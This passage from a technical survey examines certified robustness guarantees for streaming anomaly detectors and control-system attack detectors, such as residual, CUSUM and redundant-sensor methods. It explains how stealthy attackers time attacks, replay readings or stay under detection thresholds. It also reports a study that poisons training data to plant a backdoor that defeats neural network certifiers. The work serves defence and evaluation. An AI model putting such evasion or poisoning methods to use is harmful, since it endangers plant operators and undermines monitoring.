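Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, faced the same problems with image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. A certificate for the whole image has the smallest radius of any pixel, and a single abstention invalidates it. They therefore choose the radius in advance, abstain on pixels that cannot reach it, and certify the rest together. They also use a less strict correction, the Holm method, which sorts the N test results from strongest to weakest, compares them in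 turn with α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.

On street scenes of about two million pixels each, the method labelled 88% of the pixels correctly and abstained on 6%, using 100 noisy copies of each picture and a radius of 0.17. All the guarantees for a picture hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

A plant could treat its windows like pixels and apply a Bonferroni correction across a whole day. With 1,000 copies of each window and a chosen radius of σ, the correction raises the number of copies that must agree from about 877 to about 903. An attacker could still force a false alarm through any single window that falls short.

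### An average over the stream

A guarantee for a long stream doesn't have to cover every decision. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, instead limit how far an attacker can lower a model's average performance. The stream is a sequence of items x₁, x₂, …, and the model judges the latest w of them at each step. The attacker's changes may have an average size of at most ε per item:

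(1/t) Σ d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≤ ε,

where t is the length of the stream and d is the ℓ2 distance. This lets the attacker do nothing for hours and save the budget for a critical moment.

The defender adds random noise to the items and runs the model once per window, without taking a vote. This takes about a thousandth of the computation needed for smoothing with 1,000 copies. However, each decision depends on a single random draw, so the guarantee applies to expected performance.

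The proof starts with one window and replaces its original items with the altered ones, one at a time. Replacing an item shifts the cloud of noise around it by some distance d. The chance of a correct decision can then change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new clouds, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For Gaussian noise this is

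ψ(d) = erf(d / (2√2 σ)) = 2Φ(d / (2σ)) − 1,

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of the bell curve's Φ. The whole window can lose at most the sum of ψ(d) over its items.

The next step is to add up the losses over the whole stream. Each item appears in at most w windows, so the average loss per decision is at most w times the average of ψ(d).

The last step uses the shape of ψ, which flattens as d grows, so doubling a change less than doubles its effect. The average of ψ(d) is therefore never more than ψ of the average change (Jensen's inequality), and

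average loss ≤ w ψ(ε).

The bound does not depend on the length of the stream. It also holds if the attacker can alter an item separately for each window it appears in, where ε is the average over all these alterations.

With w = 2, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, ψ(ε) is about 0.0995 and the average loss is at most 0.20, so a detector that is right 95% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time. With w = 50, the bound is almost 5, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

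| Items per window, w | Bound on the loss at ε = 0.1 | Largest ε that keeps the loss to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 50 | no information | 0.004 |

A better proof wouldn't help much at w = 50, because the attacker can change every fiftieth reading by 5 and leave the rest alone. The average change is still 0.1, but each window contains one changed reading and so has changed by 12.5 times the noise level.

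An item can also be a block of readings. If a detector splits each 50-step window into two blocks of 25 steps and moves forward one block at a time, w is 2. An attacker who changes every reading by 0.02 then changes each block by 0.02 × √25 = 0.1, and the bound on the loss is 0.20. Treating each reading as an item gives a bound of 1.0 for the same attack. But with blocks, the detector makes a decision only every 25 steps, and a budget of 0.1 per block no longer covers an attacker who puts the total change for 25 readings, 0.5, into one of them.

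Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi used large blocks in their experiments. One model recognised spoken digits from blocks of 4,000 audio samples, or a quarter of a second, and the other recognised activities such as walking from blocks of 250 motion readings on six channels. In the main tests, w was 2. The attack searched for the smallest change to the newest block that would cause a mistake, and saved its budget if that change was too large. The smoothed models always performed better under attack than the bound guaranteed, and smaller windows gave stronger guarantees. The activity model needed noise with a standard deviation of 4 to 10, although the readings had a standard deviation of 1. Few anomaly detectors would still detect a subtle fault under that much noise.

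Even a good bound on average performance can allow an attacker to hide every anomaly. In the server data, the 4% of minutes that are anomalous come to 58 in an average day. A loss of 0.20 allows 288 more wrong decisions a day. The attacker could use 58 of them to hide all the anomalies and still have 230 left for false alarms. If π is the share of windows that are anomalous, the theorem guarantees only that

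loss of recall ≤ w ψ(ε) / π and rise in the false-alarm rate ≤ w ψ(ε) / (1 − π).

With π = 0.04, the limit on false alarms is about 21 percentage points, which is weak but still informative. For evasion the formula gives 5, which is more than the largest possible drop in recall, 1, so it doesn't rule out recall falling to zero. An attacker who uses the whole budget on the anomalous 4% of the stream can change each item there by 2.5 on average instead of 0.1. To guarantee that recall falls by no more than half, the defender would have to assume a budget of about 0.01.

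### Models that remember everything

Some models use the entire past instead of a fixed window, including detectors that carry an internal state from one reading to the next or keep learning. Researchers have proved stream-wide guarantees for such models in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise to everything the program observes and certify the outcome of a whole run. If the run succeeds with probability p without an attack, it succeeds with at least probability

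Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

under an attack with a total ℓ2 size of B.

"Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome, so for a detector it could mean catching a particular fault or raising fewer than ten false alarms in a day. The formula matches the one for a single window, but B now covers the whole run. An attacker who can make a change of size ε at every step has a total budget of ε√H after H steps, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, spell out in their own version of the guarantee. With p = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, it weakens quickly:

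| Steps | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,440 | practically 0% |

Kumar, Levine and Feizi show that nobody can improve this formula without further assumptions about the model and its environment. In the worst case, everything later depends on the first observation, so the attacker uses the whole budget on it. This cannot happen with a fixed-window model, because each observation leaves the window after w steps.

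The formula can be far too pessimistic for tasks that don't fit this worst case. In the video game Pong, the guarantee was useful for a single round, which takes about 100 steps, but not for a full game, which lasts until one side scores 21 goals. One round barely affects the next, so an attacker needs more budget to disrupt more rounds. The proof, however, assumes that one early change could ruin them all. Most monitoring probably resembles the full game, since a disturbance on Monday rarely determines whether a detector catches a fault on Thursday.

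Wu and colleagues also certify each action separately. As with a quiet day, the whole sequence of actions is guaranteed to stay the same only if the change at each step is below the smallest radius in the sequence. For larger changes, they trace every action that could differ and search the resulting sequences for the lowest total reward. A detector that only raises alarms doesn't need this search, because its alarms don't change the readings. If an alarm shuts down a pump, however, later readings depend on earlier decisions.

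### Attackers who react

An attacker watching a live system can use its earlier outputs to plan the next change. A single-window certificate still holds, provided the defender draws the noise after the window arrives and the attacker cannot predict it.

In a stream, the defender adds noise to each observation as it arrives, and the attacker may learn about that noise from the system's next actions. The attacker can then base later changes on earlier noise. The proof for a single window assumes that the attack shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, but when the changes depend on earlier noise, the shift differs between copies and can distort the shape of their distribution.

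Kumar, Levine and Feizi had to extend the proof to cover an attacker who reacts. They first show that making random choices gives such an attacker no advantage over following the best fixed plan for reacting. They then merge the attacker's last two changes into one of the same total size, which leaves the worst-case probability unchanged, and repeat until the entire budget falls on the first step. An attacker who reacts therefore cannot push the success rate below the formula's bound for one who doesn't. In practice, reacting may still help the attacker a great deal, because real systems are rarely as fragile as the worst case.

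### Choosing when to attack

Attackers can also gain by choosing when to attack. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies an attacker who may alter only k items in a stream and must decide on each one as it passes. This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer must accept or reject each candidate before seeing the next. The paper's method helps the attacker find the items that are easiest to misclassify, and can make a weak attacker about as successful as a stronger one.

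*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) applies selective attacks to live forecasts of household electricity use. The attacker knows the forecasting model but stores only recent data. At each step, it estimates the range in which the next reading should fall and attacks if that range is unusually wide compared with recent ones. The attacks hit fewer than 10% of time steps, often during peaks in demand. On those steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that ignored timing.

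The researchers say they target the moments when the model is most confident, but a wide range normally means low confidence. Some of the extra error may therefore come from choosing steps that are already hard to forecast, especially since the researchers measured the error only on the attacked steps. Even so, a forecasting detector uses this error as its anomaly score, so an attack like this could trigger false alarms.

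Selective attacks were also harder to spot. On one dataset, the F1-score of a method for recognising altered inputs fell from 0.434 to 0.248. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) found a small difference in the other direction. When an attack on an energy forecast altered only 40% of the time steps, the share of attacks that a different detection method missed fell by 0.9 percentage points. To do similar damage while altering fewer steps, the attacker had to change each one more, which made the changes easier to notice.

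A certificate's coverage of a selective attack depends on how it measures the attack budget. Suppose an attacker changes 10% of the readings on one channel by 0.05 each. The average change is 0.005 per reading, so with windows of 50 steps and σ = 0.4, the sliding-window theorem limits the average loss to about 25%. If the attacker spreads the changes evenly, each window contains five of them and changes by an ℓ2 distance of 0.11. If the attacker concentrates them in a peak in demand, a window there can change by 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35. A single-window certificate must cover changes of that size to protect the decisions made during the peak.

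## What can a certified decision still get wrong?

A certificate proves that a decision is stable, but operators want to know whether it is right and whether someone has tampered with the data, and stability alone doesn't establish either. A certified decision can be wrong because the attacker changed more than the defender assumed, because a real fault is smaller than the certified radius, or because some of the records never arrived.

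### What the operator can conclude

The operator sees only the received window, but if that window's certified radius covers the attacker's budget, the original window would have led to the same decision. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* for a classifier that checks every live input and abstains when the check fails. The argument works for any distance that is the same in both directions, including DTW. The operator still can't tell whether anyone altered the data, only that any alteration within the budget didn't change the decision.

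The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker exceeded the budget, and there is no way to tell from the certificate whether that happened. Suppose an attacker replaces the anomalous tank window (50, 53, 54, 50) with four readings of 50, an ℓ2 change of size 5. The forged window has a score of 0 and an ℓ2 radius of 3, the largest this detector can give a normal window. The genuine normal window (50, 50, 51, 50) has a radius of only 2. The gap is wider in DTW distance, where the forged window keeps its radius of 3 because a flat window has no slack, while the corrected formula gives the genuine window a radius of 0.27.

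Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, found something similar with image classifiers. They made changes that were larger than the certified radius but still looked natural. On small photographs, with noise of σ = 0.5, the altered and misclassified pictures had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for untouched ones. On larger photographs at the same noise level, the altered pictures had the smaller mean radius (0.38, compared with 0.61), although there the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes. All these certificates were technically correct. The size of the radius therefore doesn't show whether a window is genuine or forged.

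A certificate is useful only if its budget is a realistic limit on what an attacker would change. In image research, a small budget usually stands for a change that people would not notice. But nobody looks through the 1,900 readings in a server window, so an attacker who can rewrite them has little reason to keep the changes small, except to get past other checks. A budget is easier to defend when physics limits the attacker. Someone who can push a float gauge up or down by 0.8 cm, but cannot reach the network, can change a window of four readings by at most 0.8 × √4 = 1.6, which is within a certified radius of 2.

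### Are certificates worth having?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". A certified radius only limits how close the nearest window with a different decision can be. Researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is true only if the input is untouched and the model has classified it correctly. Researchers can check this on labelled test data, but operators cannot check it on live data. If a live window was forged before the model received it, the different decision may be the right one. COUTA's results on the credit-card data are an extreme case of decisions that are stable but give an operator no information.

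Much of their concern is that teams who believe their detector is "certified" may see no need for other safeguards, especially if nobody has explained which attacks the guarantee leaves out. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it.

Certificates may also help attackers by showing them which changes are too small to succeed and so not worth trying. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack on image classifiers that used the certificates found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and it recommends keeping certificates confidential. The guarantee still holds, because every successful change has to be larger than the certified radius. Secrecy does little against a white-box attacker, who can compute the certificates without help. Still, a plant has no reason to send its radii over the same unencrypted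 network as its sensor readings.

Mangal and colleagues argued for certificates two years earlier, partly because a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. They accept that distances such as ℓ2 leave out many realistic changes, but defend these distances as a minimum requirement because nobody can give a general definition of "similar" that is precise enough to prove anything about. A second neural network could judge similarity instead, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

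The two papers disagree most about what a failed check means. Cullen and colleagues say the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. Mangal and colleagues say a failed check guarantees nothing and that attackers can exploit it.

For anomaly detectors, the evidence favours Mangal and colleagues on this point, because uncertified windows are common even when nobody is attacking. COUTA left 22% of the server windows without a DTW certificate. If one window in 1,000 were forged and no forged window had a certificate, only about one in 220 uncertified windows would be forged. A successful check is more useful than a failed one, provided the operator has good reason to believe that any changes stay within the budget. Cullen and colleagues have a stronger argument when the attacker can rewrite data freely, because the original could then lie outside any realistic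 radius.

### When there is no certificate

A system that requires a certificate needs a rule for windows that don't get one. It can raise an alarm, stay silent or ask a person.

In the tank example, suppose the defender requires a radius of 1. The detector can then certify silence for a window that scores 2 or less and an alarm for one that scores above 4. It abstains on everything in between. Raising an alarm whenever the detector abstains has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 3 to 2, and staying silent has the same effect as raising it to 4. The table shows how large a change the attacker then needs for the two example windows, which score 5 and 1.

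| Rule for uncertified windows | Effective threshold | Change that hides the anomaly | Change that causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate required | 3 | 2 | just over 2 |
| Raise an alarm | 2 | 3 | just over 1 |
| Stay silent | 4 | 1 | just over 3 |

With any valid certificate, each rule fully protects against one kind of attack. Suppose the detector raises an alarm whenever it cannot certify silence up to the attacker's budget b. The attacker then cannot hide a window that would originally have raised an alarm. Hiding it would require a received window whose silence is certified up to b, and that certificate would mean the original was silent too. By the same reasoning, the attacker cannot force a false alarm from a detector that stays silent unless it can certify an alarm up to b.

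Protecting against one kind of error in this way can increase the other. If a detector raised an alarm on every abstention, the roughly 317 windows a day that COUTA might leave uncertified on each server would all become alarms, even without an attacker. An attacker could cause more, for example by adding the small spike that removes a flat window's DTW certificate. Staying silent on abstentions can instead miss real anomalies. The anomalous tank window has a DTW radius of 0, so a detector that needs a DTW certificate before raising an alarm would miss it even without tampering.

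Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, analyse the fallback as a target in its own right. A cheap fallback, such as a simpler model or a fixed rule, usually performs worse than the main model. A better one, such as a human expert, costs more. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, then

average performance = (1 − a) × main model + a × fallback,

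average cost = main model + a × fallback.

If the detector processes one window a minute and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing the windows it abstains on takes 3.6 hours a day at a 1% abstention rate and 79 hours at 22%. If an attacker could make the detector abstain on every window, 15 people would have to be reviewing at all times. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle every window, not just the occasional difficult one.

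They also distinguish offline certification, which measures before deployment how many test inputs get a certificate, from online certification, which checks each live input. The certified shares that Liu and colleagues report are offline figures, so they predict live performance only if the live data resemble the test data. Attackers can prevent that resemblance.

To demonstrate this, Lorenz and colleagues planted a backdoor in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They added 1% poisoned examples to the training data so that a small mark on an image would make the certificate fail. The table shows the share of images certified against changes of up to 2% of the full brightness range per pixel.

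| Training method | Unmarked images, clean training | Unmarked images, poisoned training | Marked images, clean training | Marked images, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Against attacks | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| For certification | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

A defender who tested the poisoned network on unmarked images would notice almost no sign of the poisoning. In another experiment with ordinary training and 1% poisoned data, the certified share for marked images fell further, from 88.3% to 3.5%.

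According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1% of the data can reduce the certified share by up to 95 percentage points. The detailed results show that the 95-point drop came from a more powerful attacker who controlled the training itself. The resulting network still classified 98.6% of the marked images correctly, but it could not certify any of them at the largest radius tested.

When networks were trained for certification on poisoned data, 93.6% of the marked images had a certificate at the largest radius tested. Yet these networks recognised only 8.8% of marked images on average over the five radii, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. At the largest radius, a defender who relied on the certificates would have accepted nearly all of the networks' answers on marked images.

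The attack worked by giving the poisoned images random labels, so it doesn't transfer directly to a detector trained on unlabelled normal data. The researchers also tested certificates based on bound propagation, although they think smoothing probably has similar weaknesses. Three existing backdoor defences helped little.

### Stable decisions miss small faults

The certificate for the normal tank window (50, 50, 51, 50) guarantees that the detector raises no alarm for any change with an ℓ2 size of up to 2, whatever causes it. If a leak lowers all four readings by 1 cm, the change has a size of exactly 2, so the detector raises no alarm. A certificate against false alarms therefore also proves that the detector misses every real fault within the radius. Likewise, a certified alarm guarantees a false alarm for any normal window within its radius.

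The distance between normal and faulty windows limits how much protection a detector can offer against both hidden anomalies and false alarms. If a normal and a faulty window are a distance D apart in ℓ2, and the detector judges both correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D. Otherwise the detector would have to both raise an alarm and stay silent on some window between them. The two example windows are √18, or about 4.2, apart, and their radii add up to 4. If a fault moves a window by only 1, the radii can be at most 0.5 each, or one can be larger if the other is smaller.

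Mangal and colleagues assume that this conflict does not occur when they turn test results into a guarantee. They prove that a model's accuracy under attack is at least the share of inputs that it classifies both correctly and with a certificate. The proof requires inputs with different true labels to be at least twice the attack budget apart. They cite evidence that standard image datasets meet this condition, but many faults in a plant develop gradually. When a leak starts as a trickle and grows, some faulty windows will be almost identical to normal ones.

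Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that certified models can miss changes that matter to people. They tested a model certified to recognise at least 87% of handwritten digits correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand to look like other digits, and 40 people judged the results. On edits within the 0.4 limit, the model gave the same answer as the people only 12% of the time, because it kept returning the original digit, as its certificate guaranteed.

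On automatically altered digits that people now read differently, an undefended network agreed with people's new reading 51% of the time, while five models built to resist attacks agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the choice of distance. They call a distance aligned with the truth if inputs of the same class are always closer to each other than to any input of another class. ℓ2 distance does not meet this condition. For example, a window might contain the earlier valve signal, which switches at every step, and a tank level that should stay constant. A one-step delay in the valve signal may be harmless, but it changes the window by about 7.1, while a leak that lowers the level by 0.5 for all 50 steps changes it by only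 3.5. Any certified radius large enough to prevent a false alarm from the delay would also guarantee that the detector misses the leak.

A better distance would help, but constructing a perfectly aligned one is provably as hard as the classification task itself. If every fault were further from normal data than any harmless variation, measuring that distance would be enough to detect faults perfectly.

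Certifying a window as normal guarantees that the detector will miss some real anomalies, but with current certificates these are small because the radii are small. With an ℓ2 radius of 1.23, the detector is guaranteed to miss a steady shift in one channel over 50 steps if the shift is at most 0.17 standard deviations. This limit grows in proportion to the radius.

### Faults that consist in timing

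Liu and colleagues prefer DTW because they regard small shifts and stretches in time as leaving a series' meaning unchanged. That is reasonable for an inaccurate clock or a slow network, but some faults are themselves delays. Suppose that a pump starts and a valve should open one step later. In the faulty case, the valve opens four steps after the pump starts:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
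|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valve, normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valve, late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For three extra steps the pump pushes against a closed valve, which can damage the pump. In both windows, both devices start off, then the pump turns on, then the valve opens. DTW can stretch the normal window's pump-only stage to match the late window's, so the DTW distance between the windows is 0, while the ℓ2 distance is √3, or about 1.7. Any DTW certificate for the normal window would therefore prove that the detector misses the late valve.

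Current certificates don't cover most valve faults. If the pump and the valve each switch once near the middle of a 50-step window, by a height of h, the slack R is 4h with a band of four steps. At σ = 0.5 and with 1,000 noisy copies, a certificate is possible only if h is below about 0.31 standard deviations, but a valve that is open half the time moves by 2 standard deviations when it switches. A stronger certificate that covered such windows would rule out detecting these faults.

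A fixed rule, such as SWaT's time limit for opening a valve, can catch this fault without an anomaly score. Plant operators who want protection against time shifts need such rules wherever timing matters.

### Changes that a distance misjudges

An attacker who takes over one sensor can replace its whole signal, for example with a recording from another day. If the channel has a standard deviation of 1 and the recording is unrelated to the present signal, the change over 50 steps has an ℓ2 size of about √(50 × 2) = 10, even though it affects only one of the 38 metrics in a server window. To certify a radius of 10 with 1,000 noisy copies, a defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 4.1, four times that of the data. DTW doesn't help, because a recording from another day is not a small shift of today's signal.

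With the same ℓ2 budget of 10, an attacker could instead change all 1,900 readings by about 0.23 each, which requires control over every metric. The two attacks have the same ℓ2 size, although taking over one sensor is usually much easier than taking over 38. A limit on the number of compromised sensors describes the first attacker better.

Cullen and colleagues give a general formula for converting a certificate from one distance to another. An ℓ2 radius of 1.23 on a server window covers these attackers:

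| What limits the attacker | Largest limit covered |
|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | 1.23 |
| Change to each of the 1,900 readings | 0.028 |
| Change to each reading of one 50-step channel | 0.17 |

The limit in the second row is so small that an attacker could go well beyond it and still look weak to an operator.

Making the radius larger would bring back the earlier problem of missed faults. A normal window with an ℓ2 radius of 10 would be safe from most false alarms caused by a forged channel, but the detector would also be guaranteed to miss a real fault that moved one channel by 1.4 standard deviations for the whole window.

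### Missing and misdated records

All these certificates assume that the attacker changes only the values in a window, and that the records arrive complete and in the right place. Suppose a tank's level reads 50, 50, 53, 54, 50, 50, and an attacker deletes the third and fourth records. If the software fills each window with the next four records that arrive, without checking their times, the detector receives four readings of 50 and raises no alarm, with the maximum radius of 3. The certificate is correct for the window received, but that window joins readings from before and after the fault. RS-Del's edit-distance certificate allows for a limited number of deletions, but ℓ2 and DTW certificates as published compare windows of equal length.

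Intrusion detection on computers has the same gap. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) reviewed systems that look for intruders in a computer's own activity records. Of the 38 papers on recent detectors that it checked on this point, 28 either trust the recording system or the stored records, or place tampering with them out of scope. None states which of its conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. Heinzl and Nissl point out that a formal proof guarantees a conclusion only for the input it is given, and cannot show that the input is true or complete.

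Clock errors can mislead a detector even without an attacker. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers that found only about 74% of the clocks were within 10 seconds of a reference. In a plant that takes a reading every second, a 10-second error between two controllers is more than twice the four-step band that Liu and colleagues use. An attacker who back-dates records can move them into a different window. Comparing the timestamps with each other may not reveal this, because forged times can be consistent. Tamper-evident logging can show that nobody has altered a record since the system stored it, but it cannot recover a reading that was lost or falsified before then.

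## Which guarantees do not depend on a small perturbation?

Attackers need not keep their changes small, so researchers in control theory and statistics have proved guarantees that don't assume they do. For example, some limit the damage an undetected attacker can do, some hold as long as only a limited number of sensors are compromised, and others limit the rate of false alarms. Most protect against either hidden anomalies or false alarms, but not both.

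### Limiting the damage

Control engineers often use a residual detector, a forecasting detector based on a model of the plant. The residual is the actual reading minus the prediction. In a chi-squared test, the detector divides the residual by its usual standard deviation, squares the result and raises an alarm if this score exceeds a threshold. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the threshold determines the average time between false alarms. For one sensor read once a minute, allowing residuals of up to 3.39 standard deviations gives one false alarm a day on average.

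That false-alarm rate holds only if nobody is attacking. An attacker can trigger an alarm by sending a reading far from the prediction, and no threshold prevents this.

To stay hidden, an attacker must keep every residual below 3.39. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculate how much damage the attacker can still do within that limit. They assume the attacker knows the plant and the detector completely, sees the true readings and can replace all of them. The attacker can therefore choose the residuals the detector receives.

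The damage comes from the controller, which uses each residual to correct its estimate of the plant's state. False residuals push the estimate away from the truth. The controller then keeps the estimate near its target while the real plant drifts. The size of the error follows

next error = F × current error + L × residual,

where F is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks by itself in one time step, and L is how strongly the estimate reacts to a residual.

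Suppose that normal residuals have a standard deviation of 1 °C or 1 cm, that L is half of F, and that the attacker holds the residual at 3.39. The outcome depends on the plant:

| Plant | F | Error after 10 minutes | Error after an hour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven that loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute | 0.9 | 9.9 °C | 15.2 °C | 15.3 °C |
| Water tank | 1 | 17 cm | 102 cm | none |
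| Chemical reaction that heats itself | 1.05 | 22 °C | 629 °C | none |

The effect of each false correction on the oven fades, so the oven's error can never exceed L × 3.39/(1 − F). In the tank, every centimetre of error remains, and the reaction amplifies each error, although a real reactor would fail long before it was 629 °C too hot. Murguia and Ruths prove a similar upper limit for stable plants with any number of variables, and show that hidden attacks can make an unstable plant's error grow without limit.

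If the residuals follow a bell curve, operators can have far fewer false alarms without allowing much more hidden damage. Going from one false alarm an hour to one a year only about doubles the oven's limit, from 10.8 °C to 21.4 °C.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test does better against slow attacks because it takes earlier residuals into account. At each step it adds the new score to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance b, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The allowance has to be larger than the average score in normal operation, which equals the number of sensors. Otherwise the total would climb until it caused a false alarm.

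With one sensor and b = 2, an attacker who stays hidden can sustain a residual of at most √2, or about 1.41. The threshold only determines how far the attacker can temporarily exceed this. The oven's limit falls from 15.3 °C to 6.4 °C. The tank's drift still has no limit, but reaching 30 cm takes about 40 minutes instead of 18.

### Measuring damage against false alarms

The usual detection measures are of little use for evaluating detectors against an attacker who adapts to the detector and always stays below its threshold, because the detection rate is then zero by definition. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) therefore compares detectors by the most damage a hidden attacker can do per unit of time, for a given average time between false alarms.

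One experiment used a six-stage water treatment plant. One tank's inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attacker reports a slower rise than the real one, and must get the reported level 0.3 m below the real level to cause an overflow. In 20 hidden attacks averaging 40 minutes each, a test that checked one residual at a time could prevent an overflow only if its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented an overflow with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms.

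That is still eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank. The figure is uncertain because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms.

Another attack falsified the readings of the water's acidity. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes. A hidden attacker could push the pH that low in less than three minutes if the detector used a linear model, but needed more than five minutes if it used the best nonlinear model. No model could prevent this drop indefinitely, so the better one only gives operators a little more time to notice the problem in some other way.

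The same trade-off appears in power grids. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) notes that strict limits on false alarms require a high threshold, which makes hidden attacks more effective. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) still uses both tests as its established detectors, and describes a version of CUSUM that monitors each measurement separately with its own settings.

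*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) proposes switching between thresholds at random. Suppose the oven's operators spend 60% of the time on a threshold that gives one false alarm a week and 40% on one that gives one an hour. The attacker knows both thresholds but not which one is active. A residual of 2.39 always stays hidden. A residual of 3.89 does more damage but has only a 60% chance of staying hidden. If a detected attack is worth nothing to the attacker, the larger residual is worth 0.6 × 3.89 = 2.33 on average, so the attacker does better to stay below the lower threshold. Operators then get about 10 false alarms a day, compared with 24 if they always used the lower threshold, and no more hidden damage. An attacker who needs to succeed only once may still try the larger residual.

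All these false-alarm rates assume that the noise follows a bell curve. *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations* (Li and Martínez, 2020) assumes only that extreme values are rare. Its detector uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the latest residuals with a sample recorded in normal operation. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average amount by which the values in one sample must move to match the other. The paper proves that, without an attack, the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit. In a simulation with a limit of 5%, the actual rate was 3.68%, or about 53 false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

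To stay hidden from this detector, an attacker has to send residuals that resemble normal noise. In the simulation, the average of the latest 100 residuals could differ from the recorded average by at most 0.158, the alarm threshold. Li and Martínez also calculate a region that the plant will probably stay within during a hidden attack. Their simulated plant is stable, like the oven. An attacker who only wants to cause an alarm can still send residuals that look nothing like normal noise.

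### Limiting the number of compromised sensors

Suppose three gauges measure the level of the same tank, and the attacker controls one of them. The median of the three readings lies between the other two gauges' readings, however extreme the forged one is. If those two readings are both above the alarm level or both below it, the median is on the same side, so the attacker can neither hide an anomaly nor cause a false alarm.

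This protection fails when two gauges are compromised. Readings of 50, 80 and 80 could mean that the level is 80 and one reading is false, or that the level is 50 and two readings are false, and no algorithm can tell which is the case.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) prove a general version of this result in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*. It applies to linear plants whose sensors may measure different things, and uses readings from several time steps. The attacker controls a fixed set of q sensors, unknown to the defender, and can make them report anything. The defender can always recover the plant's true state only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

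Suppose an attacker can compromise q of a plant's p sensors, and two states, A and B, differ on only 2q of them. If the plant is in state A, the attacker can make q of those 2q sensors report what they would in state B. If it is in state B, the attacker can make the other q report what they would in state A. The defender receives the same readings in both cases and can't tell the states apart. Since two states can differ on at most p sensors, the defender can distinguish them only if q is less than p/2, meaning fewer than half of the sensors are compromised.

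The real limit is often much lower. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators, but if only three sensors carried information about a particular tank, the defender could tolerate the compromise of just one of the three.

Working out which sensors to distrust can take a lot of computation, because there are about 12.8 billion ways to choose 10 devices from 51. Fawzi and his co-authors replace this search with an efficiently solvable optimisation problem, although it may tolerate fewer compromised sensors. Their exact recovery of the state also assumes noise-free readings, and with noise the defender can recover it only approximately.

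This guarantee is unusual because it covers both hidden anomalies and false alarms without limiting how much a compromised sensor's readings can change. However, it assumes that the plant behaves as its model predicts. A leak breaks that assumption, so genuine readings of the fault may look forged. Using several gauges on the same tank avoids this problem because comparing their readings doesn't require a model.

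### Adding a secret signal to the controls

In the tests by Erba and colleagues, an attacker who controlled all the channels hid every anomaly on the simulated water network by replaying old readings. Mo and Sinopoli (2009) showed in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* that in many control systems the alarm rate soon returns to normal after a replay begins, because the recorded readings are consistent with one another.

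Watermarking can reveal when an attacker replays recorded sensor readings. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, for example by opening a valve slightly more or less than necessary. Replayed readings reflect an old signal instead of the current one. This works only if the attacker can't learn or predict the signal.

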